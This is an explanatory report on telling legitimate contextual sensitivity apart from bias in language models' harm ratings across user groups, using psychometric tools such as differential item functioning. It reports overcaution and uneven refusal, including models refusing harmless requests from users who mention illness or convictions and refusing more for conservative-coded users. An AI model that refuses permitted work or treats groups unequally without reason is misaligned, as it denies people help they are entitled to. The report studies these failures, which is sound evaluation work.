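# Telling contextual sensitivity apart from bias in AI harm ratings across user groups

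## What it means for a harm rating to depend on the user group

A harm rating is a language model's judgment, on a yes/no or ordered scale, of how harmful a request, response or other text is. Developers use these ratings to filter content, decide what a chatbot should refuse and score other models for safety. The rating can change when the prompt describes the user. Some of these changes are bias, but others are right because the same advice endangers some people more than others. Test developers faced a similar problem decades ago, when one group of pupils did worse than another on certain exam questions. Two of their tools, differential item functioning and measurement invariance, also apply to harm ratings.

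Take an invented case. A model rates two replies on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful). One reply recommends an antihistamine sleeping pill after a week of bad sleep, and the prompt gives the user's age as 35 in some runs and 75 in others. The other reply gives the opening hours of a mosque, and the prompt describes the user either as Muslim or as having no religion. The average ratings, also invented, come out like this:

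| Reply | Baseline user | Comparison user | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping-pill advice | aged 35: 1.9 | aged 75: 2.7 | +0.8 |
| Mosque opening hours | no religion: 1.1 | Muslim: 1.9 | +0.8 |

These numbers don't distinguish the two gaps, because each average depends only on the model's answers and the user description it was given. The two rows differ only in whether the reply puts the comparison user in more danger, which the averages don't measure.

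There is good reason to think the pill is more dangerous for older adults. The American Geriatrics Society (2023) advises them to avoid first-generation antihistamines, because the body clears these drugs more slowly with age and they can cause confusion. The MSD Manual's *Drug Categories of Concern in Older Adults* (2025) says more generally that some drugs are reasonable for younger adults but too risky for most older ones. Other sleeping pills also carry risks. The American Academy of Family Physicians warns that older adults who take several drugs acting on the central nervous system fall and break bones more often. So the rating should be higher at 75, though 0.8 may be too much or too little. No comparable fact makes a list of opening hours more dangerous to a Muslim reader, so the word "Muslim" itself most likely raised that rating.

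### Three meanings of "user group"

Both rows of the table concern the person who receives the answer. Researchers also use "group", "persona" and "profile" to mean the person whose viewpoint the model is told to adopt, or the people the content is about. The test for whether a difference in ratings is legitimate depends on which of the three is meant.

When the group is the recipient, a difference in ratings is legitimate if the content is more dangerous to those people. In *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), a model scored the same pieces of advice with and without a description of the user, and the safety scores for highly vulnerable users fell when the description was included, as in the sleeping-pill example. Other recipient effects are harder to defend. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) placed biographies of invented users before political questions. Llama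 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, refused 34.6% of the time when the biography suggested a conservative, 1.6 times its rate for liberal-coded users. To justify that gap, someone would have to identify a danger that an answer about, say, Ukraine poses to conservatives in particular. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) also found that refusal rates changed systematically with the identity a user declared.

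A prompt can instead tell the model to rate a text as a Muslim woman of 40 would. The model's rating should then be judged against the ratings such women actually give, rather than the danger to the reader. *PluriHarms* (2026), a study of human harm ratings, found that people with more exposure to toxic content online tended to give higher ratings, while more educated, male or liberal raters tended to give lower ones. A model that gave identical ratings under all these viewpoints would therefore get some of them wrong.

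A model can also be wrong when it gives different ratings for different groups. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) compared 23 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with human raters on politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. For each text, they measured how closely a model predicted the spread of a demographic group's ratings across a five-point scale, with and without an instruction to judge as a member of that group. Without the instruction, the models' predictions were closest to the ratings of White, college-educated raters. With it, the predictions moved towards the ratings of majority groups and away from those of minority groups, most strongly on offensiveness.

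In one of their examples, four men and four women rated an angry Reddit comment about men who legislate on women's bodies. The men all chose the midpoint or the point just below it. Two of the women found the comment not offensive at all, one chose the midpoint and one found it very offensive, so the two groups had the same average. When told to answer as a woman, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all", the rating chosen by only two of the four women. Eight raters are too few to support conclusions about men and women in general, but in a sample of any size, groups with the same average can have quite different judgments.

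The group can also be the target, the people a text is about. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, took 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a published test suite for hate-speech detection, and filled each with the names of seven groups, so that only the group changed. All four models they tested agreed well with the benchmark overall (balanced accuracy above 0.95), but two of them missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about the other six groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. In 22 of the 30 templates where one model missed the statement about women, its stated reason was that the sentence expressed personal dislike or was aimed at an individual, yet it labelled the same sentence an attack on a protected group when another group was named.

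Whether a difference between targets is legitimate depends on the definition of harm. Wang and Song reran the test with HateCheck's own definition of hate speech in the prompt, which lists sex as a protected characteristic but leaves out immigrants. The gap for women remained, contrary to the definition, while one model stopped treating attacks on immigrants as hate speech, which is arguably what the definition requires. The same question applies to *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which found that, among religious groups, models refused harmful requests about Jews and Muslims most often and about Taoists least often. Part of that gap could be defended if an insult does more damage to a group that is often attacked, but not if harm is defined by the words alone.

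Some studies combine these arrangements. In *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025), a model playing a Muslim and a model playing a Catholic both rate hate speech directed at Muslims. "Ratings differed for Muslims" could then refer to the persona giving the ratings or to the target of the speech, and a careless reader might well think it refers to users.

### The terms

An item is one thing to be rated, such as the reply about the sleeping pill, or one question on a rating form. The construct is the property the ratings are meant to measure, which here is a specified kind of harm to specified people. A construct can't be observed directly, so psychometricians, who study psychological and educational measurement, treat it as a latent trait and estimate it from many responses, as examiners estimate a pupil's ability in mathematics from forty questions.

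In this report, a rating run usually takes the place of the pupil. A rating run is one pass of one model through all the items under one profile, which is the description of the user in the prompt. The latent trait is the model's general tendency to rate items as harmful during that run. (If the items are instead the questions on a rating form, the text being rated takes the pupil's place, and the trait is its harmfulness.) The evaluator compares the focal group with a baseline called the reference group.

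Suppose that runs for users aged 75 give higher harm ratings than runs for users aged 35 on every item, including the sleeping pill, advice on fasting, and a tip about cleaning gutters from a ladder. Psychometricians call a real difference between groups in the latent trait, here the general readiness to call things harmful, "impact". Wells explains in *Assessing Measurement Invariance for Applied Research* that two groups that differ in proficiency will differ even on a sound question, so a gap on that question is no evidence that it works differently for them. Evaluators therefore need to match the groups, or "compare the comparable", as Dorans and Holland (1992) put it in *DIF Detection and Description*. In this case, they would compare ratings of the pill only between runs for the two ages that show the same general readiness to call things harmful.

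Differential item functioning (DIF) is the gap between groups that remains on a single item after matching. If the pill's rating rises no more than the general level would predict, the item has no DIF, however large the raw gap. DIF is item-level bias when nothing in the construct justifies it. Measurement invariance is the broader condition that ratings depend on the latent trait in the same way in every group, and DIF violates that condition on a single item.

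Matching requires a common scale. To put the groups on one, the evaluator uses anchor items, which the evaluator assumes work alike in all groups. Some assumption of this sort is necessary because ratings alone cannot separate impact from DIF. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026), a review of the statistical methods, therefore distinguishes invariant items, which do behave alike across groups, from anchor items, which an evaluator has chosen to align the groups and which may not be invariant.

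Calling a difference "impact" also does not mean it is justified. If a model rated every item somewhat higher for Muslim users, those users would be worse off, but matching would remove the shift from the comparison and the mosque item might look normal.

### The item curve

For yes/no ratings, the usual description of an item is the two-parameter logistic curve. It gives the probability that a run flags the item as harmful:

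P(flag) = exp(aθ + d) / (1 + exp(aθ + d))

θ (theta) is the run's position on the latent trait. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply the probability of flagging the item climbs as θ rises, and the intercept, d, raises or lowers that probability at every θ. The ratio −d/a, often written b, is the value of θ at which the run has a 50% chance of flagging the item.

With the invented values a = 1.5 and d = −0.75, b is 0.5. A run at θ = 0.5 flags the item 50% of the time, a run at θ = 1.5 flags it 82% of the time, and a run at θ = −0.5 flags it 18% of the time.

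Group differences are easier to handle in log odds than in probabilities. The odds of a flag are the probability of a flag divided by the probability of no flag, and on the curve above their logarithm is simply the straight line aθ + d. Following Wallin and Huang, let the focal group's line have a different intercept, d + δ, and a different slope, a + γ. At any given θ, the gap between the groups is then

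gap in log odds = δ + γθ

If γ is zero and δ is not, the gap in log-odds is the same at every θ, and the item has uniform DIF. If δ is 0.6, again an invented number, the odds of a flag are about 1.8 times as high for the focal group at every θ. The gap in probability still varies. At θ = 0.5 the flag rate is 50% for the reference group and 65% for the focal group, and at θ = 1.5 the rates are 82% and 89%. Somebody who looked only at percentages might conclude that the item differs less between groups among runs that flag a lot, even though the shift in log-odds is the same.

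If γ is not zero, the gap changes with θ, and the item has non-uniform DIF. With δ = 0.6 and γ = 0.4, the gap in log odds is 0.4 at θ = −0.5 and 1.2 at θ = 1.5. The profile then matters most in runs where many things are already rated harmful. The two groups' curves would cross only at θ = −1.5, which may lie outside the range of any real run, so an item can have non-uniform DIF even if the same group has the higher log odds in every real run.

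### Two ways to get it wrong

A raw gap can reflect a relevant difference between groups rather than bias. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) criticises a family of bias benchmarks for treating every such gap as bias. A model that ignores race can score perfectly on them, although in medicine, for example, ignoring group differences can make disparities harder to correct. The paper proposes measuring whether a model can treat groups differently and, separately, whether it does so only when the context calls for it. A raw gap can also come from the choice of items. The models in Wang and Song's study seemed to over-flag harmless texts about some groups more than others, but most of that disparity vanished when the comparison used identical sentences. The disparity came largely from reclaimed slurs, insults that members of a group use among themselves, which HateCheck contains for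 only some of the groups.

The opposite mistake is to treat every item flagged after matching as biased. The sleeping-pill item would probably show DIF in any mixed set of items, since age raises the danger of that advice far more than the danger of most others. Deleting it, or training the model to ignore age when rating it, would make the ratings worse. Something similar happens in school tests. In *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, Maeda and Lu (2025) trained language models to predict DIF from the wording of 42,180 English and mathematics items, then looked for the words behind the predictions. Many of these words belonged to minor topics that the test's designers had included on purpose. Wording accounts for only part of DIF, since the predictions explained between 4% and 32% of the variation, depending on the pair of groups. Still, a flag is a reason to inspect an item, which may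 turn out not to be biased.

### Where the method comes from

DIF analysis was developed in educational testing. Holland and Thayer (1988), in *Differential Item Performance and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, applied a statistical method for comparing odds across strata to exam questions. The method sorts test takers by score, compares the two groups' odds of a correct answer within each score band, and combines the results into one odds ratio. It works well when the gap is about the same in every band. Swaminathan and Rogers (1990) extended the approach with logistic regression, which lets the gap vary with the score and so can also detect non-uniform DIF. Researchers now apply the same ideas to language models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) treats the language of a test as the group and finds significant DIF relative to English in an average of 48.3% of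 the items tested on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in many languages. At that rate, an evaluator can hardly assume that most items are sound and look only for a few bad ones.

For harm ratings, the evaluator first writes down which group differences would be legitimate, collects comparable ratings, and then chooses what to match on and which items to use as anchors. Next, the evaluator tests single items and the whole scale, and then must look for the cause of each flag before concluding that there is bias.

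## Deciding in advance which group differences would be legitimate

An evaluator should write down which group differences would be legitimate before seeing any ratings, because people can find a reason for almost any difference afterwards. If a model rates advice on fasting as more harmful for women than for men, someone will point out that some women are pregnant, but if it had rated the advice as more harmful for men, someone would have said that men put off seeing a doctor. Since people would have found an explanation for either result, the explanation isn't evidence that the model was right.

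The record can be a table with one row for each item and pair of groups. Each row gives which way the ratings should differ and the reason, if there is one. The reason may be a physical or financial fact, a law or age rule, or the group's own judgment. In the four rows below, "higher" means a higher harm rating for the group named first.

| Item | Groups compared | Expected rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
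| Advice to put a small inheritance in a savings account | recipient with $3,500 of credit-card debt; recipient with no debt | higher | financial fact: the debt costs more than the savings earn |
| Advice to a shop manager to reject an applicant who won't take off a head covering | applicant in a hijab; applicant in a baseball cap | higher | law: US employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice |
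| Mosque opening hours | Muslim recipient; recipient with no religion | same | none |
| Instructions for lighting a fire quickly | recipient with an arson conviction; recipient without one | disputed | the conviction signals only an average risk |

The first row comes from a case in the study by Kempermann and colleagues. They put interest at over 20% on card debt and about 4% on savings, so leaving $3,500 in savings for a year instead of paying off the card costs the user at least $560. The second row adapts a question from *Fairness through Difference Awareness* about Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act. The groups in that row are the targets of the advice. An evaluator working under another country's law might have to change the entry.

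None of the four rows relies on the group's own judgment. *SafeCRS* (2026), a paper on chatbots that recommend products, gives non-halal food as an example of a product whose suitability depends on the user. For a Muslim who keeps halal, the harm in eating a pork dish is breaking a rule they accept, since the dish is no more poisonous to them than to anyone else. If the model has to rate as a member of a group would, the entry should come from ratings by members of that group.

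Each row should state at least the direction of the expected difference. If a row contains only "higher", a model that raised the sleeping pill's harm rating from 1.9 at age 35 to 5.0 at age 75 would pass. Where the evidence allows, the evaluator should add a range, such as "between half a point and one and a half points".

### The disputed row

The fire question comes from a benchmark in *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark counts an ordinary helpful answer as unsafe if the user has a record of arson, because the answer could help them commit the crime again. But people mostly light fires for harmless reasons, and a higher harm rating penalises everyone with an arson conviction for what some of them might do.

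Age also signals only an average risk, since some people of 75 would tolerate the sleeping pill well. But an unnecessary warning does an older user little harm, and it is meant to protect that same user. A person with a conviction who can't get help with a campfire is made worse off to protect other people. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* suggests using John Rawls's difference principle as a guide, which holds that inequalities should bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. On that principle, extra caution for the indebted user is easy to defend, while a higher rating for the user with a conviction is harder. Someone who cares most about preventing fires could reasonably reject the principle in the campfire case.

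I don't expect an evaluator to settle this, and they can fill in the table without doing so. They can mark the row as disputed, report the result under both readings and leave the item out of any count of biased items. Sometimes they can also replace the label in the prompt with the underlying fact, such as a recent threat to burn something down.

### Benign and adverse DIF

Testing theory draws a similar line between acceptable and unacceptable differential item functioning (DIF). Roussos and Stout (1996), in *A multidimensionality-based DIF analysis paradigm*, attribute DIF to items measuring more than one thing. A mathematics question about baseball scores, for example, may also depend on knowledge of baseball. If two groups have equal mathematical ability but one knows baseball better, they will perform differently on that question.

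The DIF is benign if the test is also meant to measure the second dimension, and adverse if that dimension is a nuisance. For example, baseball knowledge is a nuisance in a mathematics test, but the ability to read a graph may well belong in a science test, even if one group is better at it.

For yes/no harm ratings, this adds one term to the item curve from the previous section. Let θ again be the run's general readiness to call things harmful, and let η (eta) be the second dimension:

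log odds of a flag = aθ + cη + d

The number c sets how strongly the item depends on η. All three coefficients are the same for both groups. For simplicity, let η have one fixed value in each group. Two runs with the same θ then differ by

gap in log odds = c × (η in the focal group − η in the reference group)

An evaluator who leaves η out of the model will see this gap as uniform DIF, the δ of the previous section. The gap disappears if the item doesn't depend on η (c = 0) or if the matched groups have the same η. When η varies within each group, the formula is only approximate, and the gap depends mainly on how much the groups' average η differs among runs with the same θ.

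Suppose that for the sleeping pill, η is the danger of sedation to this user, c is 1.5 and the two ages differ by 0.8 on η. The gap is 1.2, which makes the odds of a flag about 3.3 times as high at 75. For the mosque hours, η is the model's reaction to the word "Muslim", and the same invented values give the same gap. No test on these ratings could separate the two items. The first DIF is benign and the second adverse because harm to the user includes danger from sedation but not the model's reaction to a word. The expectation table records this decision about the construct.

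Roussos and Stout also recommend stating hypotheses about the second dimension and testing items that share it as a bundle, a method that Douglas, Roussos and Stout introduced in the same year. An evaluator could bundle ten replies that recommend sedating drugs and predict higher harm ratings for users of 75, then bundle ten replies about places of worship and predict no change for Muslim users. If each item in a bundle shifts by 0.2 points, the total shifts by 2 points. Random error in the total is only about 3.2 times (the square root of ten) the error in one item, provided the items' errors are independent and of similar size. Testing the bundle may therefore detect a shift that is too small to detect on one item.

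### Four cases

Benign and adverse DIF both concern what remains after matching. The impact that matching removes can also be right or wrong, which gives four cases:

| | The construct gives a reason | The construct gives no reason |
|---|---|---|
| **All items shift (impact)** | every item recommends a drug that is riskier with age, and all ratings rise for users of 75 | all ratings rise for Muslim users |
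| **One item shifts after matching (DIF)** | in a mixed set, the sleeping pill rises more than the rest for users of 75 | the mosque hours rise more than the rest for Muslim users |

A DIF test can detect the two cases in the bottom row but can't tell them apart, and it misses both in the top row. An evaluator who relied on it alone could pass a model that rates everything higher for Muslim users and fault one that is right about the sleeping pill. The expectation table should therefore include a row for the average of the whole set, and the evaluator should check that row against the raw ratings.

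The choice of items determines which row of this table a difference falls into. The extra risk of drugs in old age looks like impact when every item recommends a drug and like DIF when only the sleeping pill item does, even if the model gives that item exactly the same ratings in both sets.

A model can also fail by showing no difference. If its rating for each item, including 1.9 for the sleeping pill, is the same at both ages, there is no impact and no DIF, but the sleeping pill's rating should have risen according to the expectation table. Most research on user-specific safety looks for this kind of failure.

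### Safety scores with and without a user profile

Kempermann and colleagues tested whether a judge model's safety scores change when it is given information about who will read the advice. They took eight themes from health and personal finance, such as weight loss and debt, and used Reddit posts to write six questions for each. The questions contained no details about the user. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered them.

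The profiles came from people recruited online who had a postgraduate degree and said they had worked in healthcare or financial advising. For each theme, they invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability and described them by 14 factors, including income, debt, health, religion and ethnicity. The researchers kept three profiles at each level. OpenAI's o3 then scored every answer twice, once for a generic user and once for the user in the profile. It estimated how likely harm was, how severe it would be and how well the answer guarded against it, and combined these estimates into a safety score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe).

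These are the average scores for GPT-5's answers:

| Topic | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Health | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |

The other two models' answers followed the same pattern. For highly vulnerable users, scores fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe").

One of the profiles describes a 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia. The question was how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan, and the answer recommended eating a little less, weighing oneself once or twice a week and measuring one's waist. Such tracking can trigger a relapse, and the answer mentioned eating disorders only at the end, so the drop in the safety score is easy to accept. The inheritance case is less clear. The user is a delivery driver who earns $18,000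 a year and has the card debt from the first row of the expectation table. The answer told him to put the money in savings while he decided, and then to pay off high-interest debt, so the harm depends on whether he stops reading after the first step.

In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five facts about the user to the question so that the answering model could adapt. They ordered the facts either by how relevant professionals thought they were or by how likely ordinary users said they were to mention them. The order made no significant difference, partly because the two lists largely overlapped. Scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4. With five facts, the average gap between scores with and without the profile shrank from 1.86 to 0.75 points for GPT-5's financial answers, and from 2.22 to 1.44 for Claude's health answers. The added facts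 helped, but a judge with the full profile still rated the answers as more dangerous than a judge without it did.

The researchers did not validate the judge at scale against human experts, so the drop from 5 to 3 shows that o3 is sensitive to the profile, but not yet that 3 is the correct score. Part of the drop may also come from the judge's instructions, which allowed it to score highly vulnerable users one point lower than the scoring rules suggested, and users with strong resources one point higher. Medium-vulnerability users had no such adjustment, and their health scores still fell by 0.54 points for GPT-5 and 0.97 for Claude, so the instructions can't explain the whole pattern.

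Both of the highly vulnerable users whose profiles the researchers describe in detail are African American and Christian, and the researchers asked the judge what extra vulnerabilities a user's identity or culture might create. Some of the drop could come from the anorexia or the debt, which would be legitimate, and some from the ethnicity, which would need its own justification for these two questions. The published averages combine these effects.

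### A benchmark of refusals

U-SafeBench, a benchmark by In and colleagues, tests how models respond when the prompt describes the user. They define a response as unsafe for a specific user if it is safe for the general population but creates a risk for a particular group of users. A model has user-specific safety if it recognises such a response and refuses to give it. The benchmark contains 157 profiles, all built on medical conditions or criminal records, with 1,507 instructions that are harmful for the user described. Another 429 instructions come with a generic profile, such as a healthy man with no criminal record, and the model should follow these.

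The safety score is the share of harmful instructions that a model refuses. The 18 models, all from 2024 or earlier, averaged 18.6%, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 63.8%. The models followed 81.6% of the harmless instructions on average. Models that refused more harmful instructions also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

A two-step prompt helped some models. The model first listed what it should avoid saying to the user, then answered with that list in view. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safety score rose to 83.5%, and it also followed more of the harmless instructions. But the average over 15 models rose only from 21.3% to 28.0%, and several models got worse.

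The models refused 42.7% of the instructions that might assist a crime and 10.3% of those that threatened physical health. The kind of task may account for much of this gap. Many of the health items were purchases, and the models refused far less often when acting as agents, for example by buying a product (9.9%), than when answering questions (43.1%). The gap therefore doesn't establish that the models are most cautious where the reason for refusing is most disputed.

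I think the bigger weakness is the choice of harmless cases. A model that refused everyone who mentioned an illness or a conviction, and helped everyone else, would score 100% on both safety and helpfulness, even though it would refuse to tell a person with depression when the library opens. To catch this, an evaluator needs rows that pair the same group with an item unrelated to its risk, where the expected rating is "same".

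### Difference awareness

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* presents eight benchmarks, each with 1,000 questions where the right answer distinguishes between two groups and 1,000 where it treats them alike. Every question offers three choices: the first group, the second group, or no difference. Four benchmarks are descriptive, based on facts such as US law, and four are normative, based on values. One normative benchmark has questions about which of two assumptions is more harmful, and its answer key counts an assumption that fits a stereotype as worse than one that doesn't. Someone who rejects that value would dispute the answer key, and the paper advises users to choose the benchmarks they accept instead of averaging all eight.

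The first of its two measures, DiffAware, is the share of the "differ" questions on which the model picks the correct group. The second, CtxtAware, shows how far the model keeps its distinctions to the right places:

CtxtAware = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions made on "same" questions)

In an invented example, a model that picks the correct group on 600 of the 1,000 "differ" questions has a DiffAware of 0.6. If it also distinguishes between the groups on 150 "same" questions, its CtxtAware is 600/750, or 0.8. A model that always distinguished between the groups, and always picked the correct one when there was one, would have a perfect DiffAware but a CtxtAware of only 0.5. Reporting both measures therefore exposes a model that refuses indiscriminately, which would score well on U-SafeBench.

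In tests of ten models in late 2024, Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on older fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on either of the new measures, DiffAware and CtxtAware. Of the 37 earlier benchmarks the paper reviewed, 32 reward a model for ignoring group differences. More capable models had higher CtxtAware scores but not higher DiffAware scores.

Prompts that told models to be unbiased lowered DiffAware in nearly every case. When told to be fair, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was. An evaluator who adds "avoid bias" to a harm-rating prompt may therefore erase differences specified in the expectation table. The evaluator should at least also collect ratings without that instruction.

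### Should equal treatment be the default?

Many people would say that a model should treat groups alike unless there is an overwhelming reason not to. Equal treatment guards against arbitrary discrimination, and evaluators can check it easily by swapping the group and seeing whether the output changes. Allowing a model to treat groups differently can also lead it to apply stereotypes as a rule. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) warns that personal context can also lead a model to mistake a harmful request for a legitimate one.

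*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) applies this default. It inserts details such as gender and ethnicity into job applications, clinical questions and texts used to detect suicide risk, and counts shifts in the models' results as bias. Shifts in these fields get three times the weight of shifts in news summaries. Counting shifts as bias makes sense for job applications, where the qualifications stay the same. But a patient's sex can change the correct answer to a clinical question, and in those cases a model that ignored it would appear fair while answering incorrectly.

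*Fairness through Difference Awareness* replies that equal treatment is popular partly because it lets evaluators avoid thinking about context. In the anorexia case, equal ratings would require the model to ignore the patient's history. The expectation table can still default to equal treatment by marking each row "same" unless someone justifies a difference beforehand. When a row has a solid reason for a difference, equal ratings count as an error.

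The evidence so far is discouraging for letting a model fill in the table, although doing so would save work. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it's the easier rule. On the four normative benchmarks, they had ten models decide whether a situation called for different treatment before answering the question. This gave the highest DiffAware of the five prompting methods tested in 28 of 40 model-benchmark combinations.

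However, the first decision was badly lopsided. Different treatment was right for exactly half the questions, but Llama 3 8B chose it for at least 98.9% of all questions in every benchmark. GPT-5.6 Luna chose it for 96.7% of the questions about affirmative action and 10.6% of those about cultural appropriation. A model that almost always answers "differ" will tend to score higher on DiffAware whether or not it can identify the situations that warrant different treatment.

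Zhang and colleagues also replaced the models' first decisions with the correct ones, and then with the opposite ones. On the two benchmarks about which statement or assumption is more harmful, the final answers were about equally good either way. People should therefore write the expectation table for harm ratings, ideally people who know the medicine, finance or law involved, and finish it before the model under test rates anything.

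## Collecting ratings that can be compared across groups

Once the expectation table is finished, the evaluator can start collecting ratings. The comparison will be weak if the prompts for older and younger users differ in something besides age, or if a thousand ratings all come from one model and one sentence. Later statistical tests can't fix these problems.

### Two ways to lay out the data

The first layout has one row for each rating run and one column for each text. In this invented example, four runs either flag a reply as harmful (1) or don't (0):

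| Rating run | Sleeping pill | Fasting | Ladder | Mosque hours | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| model A, user aged 35 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| model A, user aged 75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| model B, user aged 35 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| model B, user aged 75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The number of flags is a rough measure of the latent trait, the run's general tendency to flag texts as harmful. Model A's run at 75 and model B's run at 35 each have three flags, so a test for differential item functioning (DIF) would compare them. This layout shows whether a particular text has DIF.

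The runs have to differ in that tendency by more than chance. If the evaluator asks about each text in a separate conversation, repeated runs of one model under one prompt differ only by chance, so matching them on their totals means matching on noise. Putting all the texts into one conversation makes the ratings depend on each other, but then the order of the questions can affect the answers. It is better to vary the runs by using several models and several wordings of the instructions, some stricter than others.

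In the second layout, the text is the thing being measured, the questions on a rating form are the items, and the model is a rater. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used this layout for hate speech. They had nine language models fill in a ten-question form that 11,143 people had already used on social media comments, with questions running from respect and insult up to violence and genocide. A form for advice might look like this, again with invented ratings from 1 to 5:

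| Text | Rater | Could it injure the reader? | Is the danger hard to notice? | Would the damage last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sleeping-pill advice | model A, reader aged 35 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| sleeping-pill advice | model A, reader aged 75 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| ladder tip | model A, reader aged 35 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| ladder tip | model A, reader aged 75 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

This layout shows whether one question on the form works differently for some groups, and whether the rater is stricter for some groups than for others. Sachdeva and Boudol's model gives the log odds that a rater chooses category k over the category just below it:

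log odds = θ − δ − α − τ

Here θ is the hatefulness of the comment (or the harmfulness of the advice), δ is the difficulty of the question, α is the rater's severity and τ is the threshold for category k. A more severe rater has a higher threshold and so flags *less*. A run with a high θ in the first layout would be a rater with a low α in the second.

The equation gives each text a single θ. If the sleeping-pill advice is more dangerous for a 75-year-old than for a 35-year-old, using the same θ for both would make a correct rating look like a change in the rater. The evaluator can avoid this by treating the advice to each reader as a separate text.

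The comparison with an exam is imperfect in both layouts. A pupil is separate from the exam paper, but *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) points out that a prompt is part of the measuring instrument and also defines who is being tested. Rewording a profile can therefore change both the test and the test-taker.

### Telling the model who the user is

An evaluator can state the user's group outright, or suggest it through a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or facts about the user's situation. Most studies use one of these cues and treat the result as true of the group.

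*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of signalling a user's demographic group to a model. Four of them gave a name or stated the user's age, gender or ethnicity, either in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or in the user's own message. The other two put an earlier conversation before the question, written either by a real person or by a language model imitating one. The paper tested seven models on four tasks: giving advice on matters such as health and salaries, checking medical claims, judging who was at fault in a personal dispute, and writing about political issues.

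The cue affected whether groups differed significantly, even though results under different cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96. The researchers tested for differences between groups in 24 combinations of a task (or one topic within it) and an attribute. They found significant differences in 1 combination with a name in the system prompt, in 20 with an explicit statement in the user's message, and in 9 with real conversations. Another cue led to exactly the same differences in only 2 of those 9. Models also advised older users to see a doctor over 10 percentage points more often, but only when the prompt stated their age.

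These tests counted every response as a separate observation, although many came from the same model and question, so some of the 20 may be weaker than they look. That can't explain the contrast between 1 and 20, because the design called for the same number of responses under each cue.

Changing the cue can reverse a gap. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked three models for medical, salary and legal advice that should not depend on race or gender. In 8 of the 9 combinations of model and task, one cue gave higher results for Black users and another gave higher results for White users, with 95% intervals that didn't overlap. A study with only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the racial gap 32.4% of the time, and about the gender gap 22.6% of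 the time. The majority may be wrong, so these figures measure how much the cues disagree, not how often a study would be mistaken.

One cause is that models often fail to pick up the hint. The researchers also had the models guess the user's race. These are the shares of prompts with a Black cue for which the model guessed "Black":

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| explicit label | 99.4% | 99.3% |
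| name (three lists) | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

If ratings don't change with the user's name, the model may not have detected the group. Cues such as names and dialect also carry information besides group membership. OLMo 2 7B, a small open model, never identified a user writing in African American English as Black, yet its answers shifted more with dialect than those of the other two models tested. Dialect is also a problem when the item being rated is the user's own request, because the ratings being compared are then of different texts.

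When an evaluator uses earlier conversations to represent each group, differences in topic can look like differences between groups. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, found that what people had talked about predicted a model's advice much better than their demographic group did. Where groups differed significantly in the salary a model recommended, the gap between the highest and lowest groups averaged about $360, while individual conversations could move the recommendation by up to $20,000. With five conversations per group, an evaluator might end up comparing job-seekers with tourists, so each group needs many more conversations and the same mix of topics.

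Wording also matters when the model answers as a member of the group. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested nine prompt formats on five models. When an English prompt told OLMo 2 32B to think of a Hispanic person and describe them, the model wrote 98.8% of the self-descriptions in another language. When the prompt gave the same identity as answers in a short interview, the model wrote all of them in English. Using names to indicate identity, or using the interview format, also made groups differ less in how many group-typical words their descriptions contained. Answers to multiple-choice opinion questions, which are closer to harm ratings, depended less on the format. For the best model, the distance from real people's answers was about 0.14 with a direct instruction and 0.12 with an interview, compared with 0.25 for random answers.

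None of these studies collected harm ratings of advice, but there is little reason to expect such ratings to be steadier. The choice of cue should depend on the claim being tested. An explicit label suits the sleeping pill case, since the question is whether the model handles age properly when the age is stated. A developer who wants to know how a filter treats its Muslim users needs the cues those users leave, such as names and earlier messages. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues and reporting the results for each, along with the range, instead of a single average.

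User profiles should vary relevant facts separately from group membership. For the sleeping pill, the evaluator can combine two ages (35 and 75) with two medical facts (takes no other medicine, already takes a sedative) to get four profiles. Comparing their ratings shows how much of a change comes from the medical fact and how much from age alone. The same design would have separated the effect of debt from that of ethnicity in the inheritance case that Kempermann and colleagues studied.

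### What counts as one respondent

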